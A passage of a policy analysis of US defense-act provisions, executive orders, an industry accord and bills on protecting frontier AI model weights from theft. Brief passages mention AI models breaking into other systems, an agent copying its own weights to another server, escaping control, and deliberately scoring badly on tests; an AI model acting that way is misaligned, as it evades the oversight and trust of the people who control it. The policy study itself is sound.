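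The broader reading fits the definition better, but the Pentagon will in effect settle the question when it writes the rule.

Two common ways of selling a model could also weaken the coverage. If the Pentagon only pays to send queries to the developer's servers, the developer could argue that the Pentagon has acquired a service and not an AI system. If the developer sells through a cloud company or a systems integrator, the Pentagon's agreement may be only with that company. The rule would then need a clause passing the duties on to suppliers, like those already in many defense contracts.

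The framework would not cover the successor model until the Pentagon bought it. This is a serious gap because a developer's newest model is likely to be its most capable and the one a foreign state would most want to steal.

### Which developers the rules would bind

Most leading developers now want Pentagon contracts. Four of them won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million, and in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) predicts that the Pentagon's buying power could turn the section 1513 requirements into an informal standard for the wider market. This is plausible for developers that use the same cluster for military and commercial work, because it is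 awkward to run two security regimes on one network.

The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements amid a dispute over limits on military use of its Claude models. A month later, the Commerce Department considered Anthropic's newest models dangerous enough to restrict under export law. A security standard imposed through defense contracts could therefore miss a developer whose models the government considers dangerous, unless that developer has another agreement with the Pentagon.

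### Section 1512 and the Senate's partnership

Section 1512 concerns the Pentagon's own conduct. It required a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, by June 16, 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy has to address threats such as tampering, malicious prompts, jailbreaks and "model extraction", in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers. The Pentagon also had to review its AI security practices and report to the armed services committees by August 31. The policy could influence what the Pentagon asks of suppliers, but it doesn't itself impose duties on them or set levels of protection.

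Another provision, section 1533, requires a framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon develops or buys. The framework must include security requirements and is due by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025). The Pentagon could use those assessments to decide which models need the strictest protection under section 1513, although Congress didn't connect the two sections.

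The Senate's version of the act, passed in October 2025, included both the procurement requirements and a public-private cybersecurity partnership to protect highly capable AI systems, according to GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) does not list the partnership. Section 1513 does direct the Secretary to seek industry's help with the framework through a new or existing public-private partnership. That gives companies a say in the rules they will have to follow, but it doesn't promise them help defending their models.

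### Progress by December 2026

Section 1513 sets only one fixed date, a June 16, 2026 deadline for a status update to Congress. The framework must include its own timelines and milestones, so the Pentagon sets the schedule for carrying it out. No framework or DFARS rule under the section had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may have shared drafts with Congress or contractors, and a classified document would not be public.

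Slow progress would be normal. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* warns that provisions depending on new procurement rules can take two to four years or longer to take effect. At that pace, the requirements would take effect between late 2027 and late 2029. CMMC took longer. Congress ordered it in the defense act for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon did not finish the contract rules until autumn 2025.

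The Pentagon has moved faster on another AI contract requirement. In October 2026 it issued standard contract language requiring AI suppliers to follow the administration's "unbiased AI" principles, ten months after the White House budget office told agencies to do so. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors may have to explain suspect outputs within 15 business days. Section 1513 allows the Secretary to take "other similar action" instead of amending the DFARS, so he could perhaps issue standard language on weight security in the same way, though he would first need a framework to put into it.

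Civilian agencies also have a new contract clause, which took effect on October 19. It comes from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. The clause applies when government data goes into or comes out of a language model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Like CMMC, it focuses on the government's data and doesn't set a standard for guarding a developer's weights.

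### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress could use the next defense act to give section 1513 a deadline or define its levels, but published summaries of the House and Senate bills mention neither. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon and a framework for deploying new models quickly. The Senate committee's version focuses on other matters, such as the use of AI agents across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

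A House provision, section 803, might work against section 1513. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes section 803 as limiting the use of certain defense contract clauses for commercial products. A frontier model that a company also sells to the public could well count as a commercial product. Whether the limit would block a new security clause depends on the final wording and any exceptions.

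Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 5601 on September 29, 2026. The bill would require some Pentagon AI contractors to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of model weights. They would have to recertify this information at least every 90 days and report within 72 hours anything that posed an acute national security risk. The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total that had either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that had.

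The bill covers insiders at the developer, whom the list in section 1513 leaves out. But it would not require a contractor to improve weak security, and neither did the 2023 reporting duty. The Pentagon would have more leverage than the Commerce Department had, because it would see the answers with each bid and could choose another supplier.

The proposal may end up in the defense act. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks's work on insider threat reporting as part of that legislation. The House Rules Committee (2026) also posted an amendment to the House bill that would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance on insider threats for AI contractors, though it is unclear whether the House adopted it.

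The House passed its FY 2027 defense policy bill on July 22, eight days after the Senate lacked the votes to begin debating its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text in mid-November, after elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers of the next Congress. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain and identified disputes over total spending and Iran as the main obstacles.

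### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI. Its security terms for vendors mostly protect the government from its suppliers. Agencies must use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

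The surest way to achieve this is to run the model on government systems, where the developer cannot turn it off. The government would then hold another copy of the weights. That copy would probably be in a national security system, so guarding it to that standard would be fairly straightforward, but the developer's commercial copies would be no safer.

The memorandum also directs the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, to the extent the law allows. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. In *AI*, a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026) advise defense contractors to assess how these provisions may affect them. One of the policies calls for measures to ensure the "appropriate confidentiality" of AI systems, so an agency might try to use the termination requirement against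 a supplier with very poor security. But the policy's wording doesn't specify how well a company must protect its model weights.

Two more instructions had a deadline of October 3. One required the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. Much like the partnership the Senate had proposed, these partnerships could include sharing intelligence, simulated attacks, help with vetting staff and better security at data centers. As with the AI Action Plan's offer of help, a developer could decline to take part or leave any weaknesses unfixed.

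The other instruction was to produce guidance on "baseline AI security practices" for agencies that do national security work. The memorandum doesn't specify an attacker to defend against or require more than one level of security in the guidance. It also doesn't mention section 1513, although the Pentagon was supposed to be writing a graded framework at the same time, with a status update due to Congress 11 days later.

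## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, three days before he issued the memorandum on military AI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a voluntary process for the government to test the models most useful to hackers before their developers release them. The order calls for security while the government has access to a model, but it doesn't require developers to protect the copies on their own servers. Officials finished the detailed terms by August but did not publish them, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from leaks.

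### How the NSA designates a model

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. In the same period, they had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

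The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase literally refers to setting the threshold, but lawyers take it to cover individual models too. According to National Law Review, the director decides whether a model meets the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this gives the final say to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, has only a consulting role, although its CAISI already tests frontier models.

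The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can go through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. It works with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

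The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public release could be considerably later.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The clause limits how officials can read section 3 but leaves their powers under other laws alone, so the Commerce Department could still restrict Anthropic's models under export law later that month. National Law Review's description of the clause as an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing is therefore too broad.

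The clause doesn't mention security either. It would not obviously forbid a rule requiring developers to guard their weights to some standard, because that rule is different from a license to release a model. But nothing else in section 3 authorizes such a rule.

### What designation means for a developer's security

Designation does not oblige a developer to do anything. The company can decline the review, and if it takes part, the order sets no requirements for the company's own servers. The order's statement of policy includes protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but none of the tasks it assigns to agencies applies that policy inside a developer's network.

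Section 2 mainly covers strengthening the government's own systems and helping others find and fix software flaws. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That could help punish someone who used AI to hack a developer and steal its model weights, but only after the theft.

The designation could have been a good basis for security levels, because it lets the government identify dangerous models by testing them. As written, however, it has only one threshold. The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The order also doesn't specify which attackers the developer of a covered model should be able to stop.

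The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. Those are real risks for the testing program, but the gap in coverage of theft would remain even if every developer joined.

Help with a developer's own security came instead through the voluntary partnerships in the June 5 memorandum. The White House also wanted the partnerships to cover distillation, and they may include technical support similar to what defense suppliers receive. The memorandum doesn't connect the partnerships to the covered-model designation, so the developer of a covered model has no special claim to this help.

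### Where a thief could find a covered model

A covered model could be exposed in three places, and the order treats them very differently.

| Where the model is | What the order calls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| With the government during the review | "Appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure | Which security standard applies, which attacker it must stop, and whether the government receives the weights |
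| With trusted partners | The developer and the government choose the partners together | Whether partners must meet any security terms |
| On the developer's own systems | Nothing | Whether the unpublished framework adds anything |

The protections for the government's access cover the right subjects, including insiders. But the word "appropriate" could mean a locked room in a classified facility or an ordinary office network with good passwords. "Access" is as vague here as in CAISI's testing agreements, and could mean anything from sending queries to receiving a copy of the weights.

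The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors. That risk exists even if the weights never leave the developer, because agencies may ask about a model's architecture, training data and safety test results.

A copy is easier to protect for a month than indefinitely. If the government capped outgoing data at the diffusion rule's rate, at which copying the whole file would take six months, a thief could take only about a sixth of it in 30 days. This advantage disappears if reviewers keep the file afterwards, and the order doesn't require them to delete it.

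The order's listed protections apply to the government's access, and it sets no equivalent terms for trusted partners. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Few of these organizations could protect model weights from a capable intruder, but they would most likely use the model through an online account. Someone who hacked them could then misuse the model for a while but couldn't copy its weights. The missing terms would matter much more if a partner ran the model on its own servers.

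In the earlier example, the developer could do everything the order describes and remain an easy target. Even if government reviewers examined its model in a guarded facility and a power company used it through a closely monitored account, the research team's copy would still be on a machine that many employees can access. A foreign spy agency would have little reason to target the model anywhere else.

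### What is known of the August framework

The 60 days ended on August 1. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed the framework was final but gave no details. The administration presented it to companies on August 4.

Reports differ on how much developers had seen by then. The Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the meeting that the same three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the companies commented on an early draft and officials then finished it without them.

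The fullest account of the framework's contents is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, a Fortune newsletter that combines other outlets' reports with information from a person familiar with the briefing. According to it, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the person said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models appear to be excluded. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, and companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch.

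Nolan also reports that submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who opens them. She quotes Axios as saying that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios based its details on three sources, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). Nobody has published the document, so these details could be incomplete or wrong.

The secure environment and the logs fit the order's call to protect models while the government has access to them. The limit on employees might go further. Nolan takes it to mean that a company's own staff could make only restricted use of the model while the government examined it. If she is right, this limit is the only reported term that could reduce the risk of theft from the developer, because an attacker would have fewer people to bribe and fewer accounts to take over.

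The gain would be modest. The restriction would last at most 30 days, and limiting who can use a model does not necessarily limit who can copy its weights. It would also come late if developers submit only models that are nearly ready to launch. By then, the three-month training run described earlier would have left about 2,200 copies on the cluster. The phrase may also apply only to the copy in the review environment, in which case the restriction would not protect the others.

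Leaving out open-weight models makes sense as far as theft is concerned, but the effect on competition is less clear. Nolan reports that some open-model companies fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, while others think lighter oversight could help smaller companies catch up.

In September, CBS News found that the framework remained unpublished and that the White House had not indicated when it might release it. No public version was known as of early December. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

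Outsiders therefore can't tell:

- what a model must be able to do before the NSA's director designates it;
- which models he has designated;
- whether reviewers receive the weights, and what kind of attacker their facilities are meant to keep out;
- whether trusted partners have to meet any security terms;
- whether a developer that takes part must improve the security of its own systems.

The order told officials to design a voluntary framework, which could extend the measure to a developer's own weights if a company agreed in it to guard its servers to a stated level. Reporting by tportal gives a slight hint that developers expected such a commitment. According to tportal, companies wanted to know in advance which obligations they would have to meet before release, but the Croatian adjective it uses for those obligations can mean either "security" or "safety". None of the leaked details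 includes a security level for developers, so it seems unlikely that the framework contains one.

### The accord and the "Super Intelligence" order

On September 29 the president signed "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", the terminology order that led NIST to rename its AI overlays. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the order applies to agencies' communications and other non-statutory documents as far as the law permits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the order called for a proposed federal definition of super intelligence by November 28. Officials could someday use such a definition to decide which models need protection. Neither account describes a security requirement in the order.

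On the same day the president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they committed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks;
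- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others.

As reported, none of these terms concerns the theft of model weights. Under the first layer, companies also agree to keep their models from breaking into other computer systems, a response to incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. Such a control might catch an agent trying to copy its own weights to another server, but it would do little to stop an employee from copying them to a hard drive.

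The outside auditor's job is to assess the controls in the accord, so a company can choose whether to have its security against theft assessed too. The audits therefore may not fix the lack of independent checks on that security, which is one of the main weaknesses in developers' own promises. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so the six companies' audits might not be comparable.

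The president called the accord morally binding. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism in it and reports that some commentators have questioned how strict and clear its controls are. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and those meetings could cover weight security. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

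On October 4, the president created an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days, until February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Baker Botts says the group is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. On December 3, its members met with the six companies that signed the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

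At that meeting, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They committed to having "minimum internal standards" in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by the same date. The White House says these standards are for internal controls, and the only controls it describes are for monitoring alignment and keeping models out of systems they shouldn't enter. A company could also include protecting its weights, but the published summary doesn't call for this.

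### Should the terms be public?

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the main use of the reviews is to let the government learn what new models can do before others find out. Early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could help American defenders and spies, but it would lose much of its value if rivals had it too. The benchmarks also need to stay secret because a developer could train its model to do well, or deliberately badly, on tests it had seen. Even keeping participation secret has some benefit, since a public list of designated models would show thieves which ones the NSA considers most dangerous.

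Voluntary terms also have practical advantages. Officials finished the framework in 60 days without a new law. A company that chooses to cooperate may tell reviewers more about a model's weaknesses.

Critics mostly accept the testing but object to the secrecy around it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls security reviews before release reasonable in principle. She wants the government to publish which capabilities trigger a review and keep the test methods classified, as it has long done under export law. For example, a company selling encryption could look up the key length at which controls applied, but not how the government assessed its product.

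She also doubts that the process is voluntary in practice, and thinks developers probably cooperate because resisting the government would be worse for them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries more about overregulation, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" in private. The order's clause on licensing would do little to reassure a company that felt it couldn't refuse.

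Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The large companies have read the rules and can plan around them, while smaller rivals have to guess. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, made a broader complaint in a statement that Nolan quotes, saying that the framework is a rulebook for protecting the public and "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it.

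The argument for secrecy seems much weaker for security terms than for tests. RAND has published its five security levels and the attackers they are meant to stop, and NIST publishes its whole catalogue of controls. If the government announced that a covered model must withstand organized criminals, developers that missed the August briefing would know what to build, and the criminals would learn almost nothing about how to get in. The level of protection need not be secret, though the layout of the review facility and the findings about particular models should be.

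In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centers don't depend on money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP. Liu concedes that another reviewer would take extra time and money but considers both manageable.

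She also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. Nobody outside the process can now judge whether an organization deserves early access. The criteria could include security requirements for partners, which the order lacks. Both proposals deal with how the government tests models and who gets them early, so neither would make the developer's own servers safer.

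*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would go much further than the June order. It calls on NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies to publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be based on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. It would cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, so it would apply to a model that can design pathogens, which the June order does not cover.

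The proposal would set levels of protection according to potential harm, but agencies would still have to decide which attackers each level must stop. It also calls for independent examiners inside the companies and for consequences if developers hide known risks. Executive Order 14409 gives the government no power to impose either measure on a developer that refuses, so imposing them would probably require an act of Congress.

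## Bills that would bind frontier developers

Developers can decline the review process in Executive Order 14409, so Congress would probably have to pass a new statute to make all of them meet a security standard. Members proposed several in 2026. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House in July. It would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for protecting the weights they keep private, and a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for those plans. The bill does not define levels of protection or specify which attackers the plans must defend against. Congress had not passed it by early December.

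### Duties that grow with the company

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the 2023 reporting requirement, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. It sorts developers by their finances and those of their affiliates over the previous 36 months, so a small laboratory owned by a large company could be placed in the top category.

| Category | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
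|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; tell the government about serious incidents, including theft of weights |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | All of the above; publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | All of the above; hire a licensed organization to judge whether the framework is good enough |

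The level of duty depends on the company's size, so a very large developer with a harmless model would face closer scrutiny than a smaller one whose model could help design a pathogen.

A company also has to pass both financial tests to count as large. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on research but sold nothing would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor, even though a foreign intelligence service might want its model. The Commerce Department couldn't fix this by regulation, because the bill lets it raise the financial and computing thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

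### What the framework must say about weights

The bill would require a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, defined as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The framework would have to explain how the developer handles nine matters, including cybersecurity "to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

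This covers a developer's own weights, wherever it keeps them and whoever its customers are. The export rule covered only weights that left the country or reached a foreign national, and section 1513 of the defense act covers only technology the Pentagon acquires. The word "nonpublic" means developers can still publish their weights. Read literally, the definition of a frontier model applies only once training has passed 10²⁶ operations, so copies saved before that point might fall outside it.

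The developer may black out parts of the published framework to protect its cybersecurity, but it must describe and justify the omissions and send the full version to the Commerce Department.

The bill is less clear about which harms the protection should prevent. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The definition expressly includes risks from storing a model, so it covers a theft that leads to a biological attack. A foreign government that stole a model to catch up with American companies might not create such a risk. The developer would still have to explain in its framework how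 it secures those weights, but anyone judging the framework's adequacy by catastrophic risk could treat this kind of theft as a minor concern.

### Who decides how much protection is enough

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary. Within 180 days of enactment, this official would have to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" covering each of the nine matters, including weight security, and would have to review them every year.

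It is unclear whether this minimum would apply to the security itself or only to the framework document. On a narrow reading, the Under Secretary could require each framework to address certain subjects, such as who can access the weights, but let the developer decide how to handle them. On a broader reading, the Under Secretary could require protocols strong enough to stop a specified attacker, such as the criminal gangs and insiders in RAND's SL3. The developer would then have to follow those protocols, because the bill requires it to comply with its own framework.

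The broader reading seems better because the bill already lists the subjects a framework must discuss, and regulations that only repeated the list would add little. But a developer challenging a strict rule in court could point out that its framework need only include "information relating to how" the developer secures its weights. Adding a sentence stating that the Under Secretary may set minimum levels of protection would remove the ambiguity.

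Two kinds of outside reviewer would check the results. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an auditor once a year to report whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking, which would guard against theft through the audit.

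If the developer from the earlier example promises in its framework to restrict access to every copy of its weights, the auditor should report the research team's poorly guarded copy as a failure to comply. But if the framework covers only the servers that answer customers' questions, the auditor could find the developer fully compliant. The Under Secretary could prevent this by requiring every framework to cover all copies.

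The second reviewer, for very large developers, would be an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, it would judge whether the framework and the developer's practices were adequate. It could criticize a framework that ignored the research team's copy, even if the developer had followed it fully.

The verifier's test is strange, however, because protection counts as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. To use invented figures, suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits, and its poor security creates a 1% chance of a theft that leads to $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, a tenth of the benefits. The verifier could accept this protection even if spending another $50 million on security would remove most of the risk. A better test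 would compare the cost of each additional safeguard with the harm it would prevent.

Verifiers would also propose their own methods and measures when they applied for a license. One could adopt RAND's levels and another could use a list of NIST controls, so two developers with the same defenses might get different results. The Under Secretary would have to find each method adequate and would be allowed to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could reduce such differences.

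After a critical assessment, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill would fine a developer for failing to respond. It doesn't directly require the developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations, but Commerce's regulations might.

### Penalties, reports of theft and emergency orders

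A developer that broke the rules on frameworks, audits or incident reports would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million. That is more than the average annual AI spending of a company at the lower spending threshold, and about 11% of the average for a company at the upper threshold. Such fines would make it much cheaper to secure a stray copy of the weights than to leave it exposed. The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could seek the penalty or a court order.

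The developer would have to report unauthorized access to the model's weights, or their theft or alteration, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody had yet used the model to cause harm. Losing the weights would not itself be a violation. After receiving a report, investigators could warn other developers about the thief's methods.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or the model's use, if either posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days and later ones up to 90 days each, and the Secretary could renew an order by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

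An order could depend on "specified safeguards or security measures". If the Secretary learned that a foreign intelligence service was inside the developer's network, he could perhaps halt training until the company had removed the intruder and secured every copy of the weights. This would be the strongest power over weight security among the measures discussed so far, but it applies only in emergencies. The danger from an ordinary weakness, such as a copy that too many employees can open, might not count as imminent until someone was already trying to steal the copy.

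The order would not help much after a theft. It would apply to modified versions of the model and to anyone knowingly working with the developer, but a foreign government running a stolen copy would have no reason to obey it.

The same section would make these orders the only way for the government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That provision might have blocked the export order against Anthropic in June, unless the Commerce Department had relied on a different justification.

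### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte had released a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It also dealt with workforce training, fraud and research. The sponsors called the draft "the start of a serious national conversation", according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the draft with state laws.

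| | June discussion draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Rules for frameworks | The Commerce Department could issue rules to carry out the law | The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements |
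| Deadline to report theft of weights | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who needs a licensed verifier | Every developer that must publish a framework | Only very large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time |
| Limits on state laws | Expire after three years | No end date |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Omitted |
| Cybersecurity title | Included | Omitted |

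The cybersecurity title has three parts, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. One would extend a 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law until 2035. Another would fund security work on widely used open-source software and require large developers to give the software's maintainers access to their models. The third would direct the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to report on the protocols protecting model weights and whether those protocols are sufficient.

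None of this would have required developers to protect their weights better. Elsewhere, the draft would have had CAISI write voluntary security standards for threats such as tampering and model extraction. The July bill is stronger on protecting weights because it would require an official to set requirements, while the draft called only for a study of whether they are needed.

The GAO study would still have been useful, because the Under Secretary would have only 180 days to write the first requirements and could have started from an independent account of what developers already do. The July bill instead has the GAO study the market for verifiers.

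The July bill drops the June draft's protection for whistleblowers, which also matters for security. Under the June draft, an employee who noticed the research team's exposed copy could have reported a violation with some legal protection from being fired. The July bill lets the public report serious incidents in confidence, which helps after a theft but doesn't cover an exposed copy that nobody has touched, because that is not yet an incident.

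The two versions also treat state laws differently. The June draft would have suspended state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the greatest effect on frontier laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the source of much of the draft. The July bill instead bars states from imposing new obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. A state could arguably still pass a rule directly requiring developers to protect their weights to a certain level, because such a rule doesn't clearly fall into any of these areas. The state would have trouble enforcing the rule, though, because under the bill it couldn't require audits or reports of theft.

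### The Senate negotiations and Anthropic's draft

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that members of both parties might introduce a Senate bill within days. The negotiators wanted to impose a "duty of care" on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and limit state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

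A power to block models mainly regulates what a model may do. A duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, could also cover how a developer guards its weights. If someone stole a model from a machine that many employees could access and then used it in an attack, a court might find the developer negligent. But judges would set the standard case by case, probably after the harm, so developers would have to guess which attackers a reasonable company ought to stop.

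Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own outline for governing frontier AI on October 7. It is based on six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasizes the government's proposed role in testing models. The outline only states aims, and Cantwell or others would still have to turn it into a bill.

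Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers a bill of its own, according to an October 16 Politico report cited in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would also register outside evaluators. Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards.

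As reported, Anthropic's draft also concentrates on what models can do, and neither CNA nor the law firm Baker Botts mentions a standard for guarding weights. The safety plans and incident reports might cover theft, as they do in the House bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the policy framework behind the draft applies to a company training very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This coverage would be better than the House bill's in one respect, because a laboratory that sold nothing would still have to comply once its research budget passed $1 billion.

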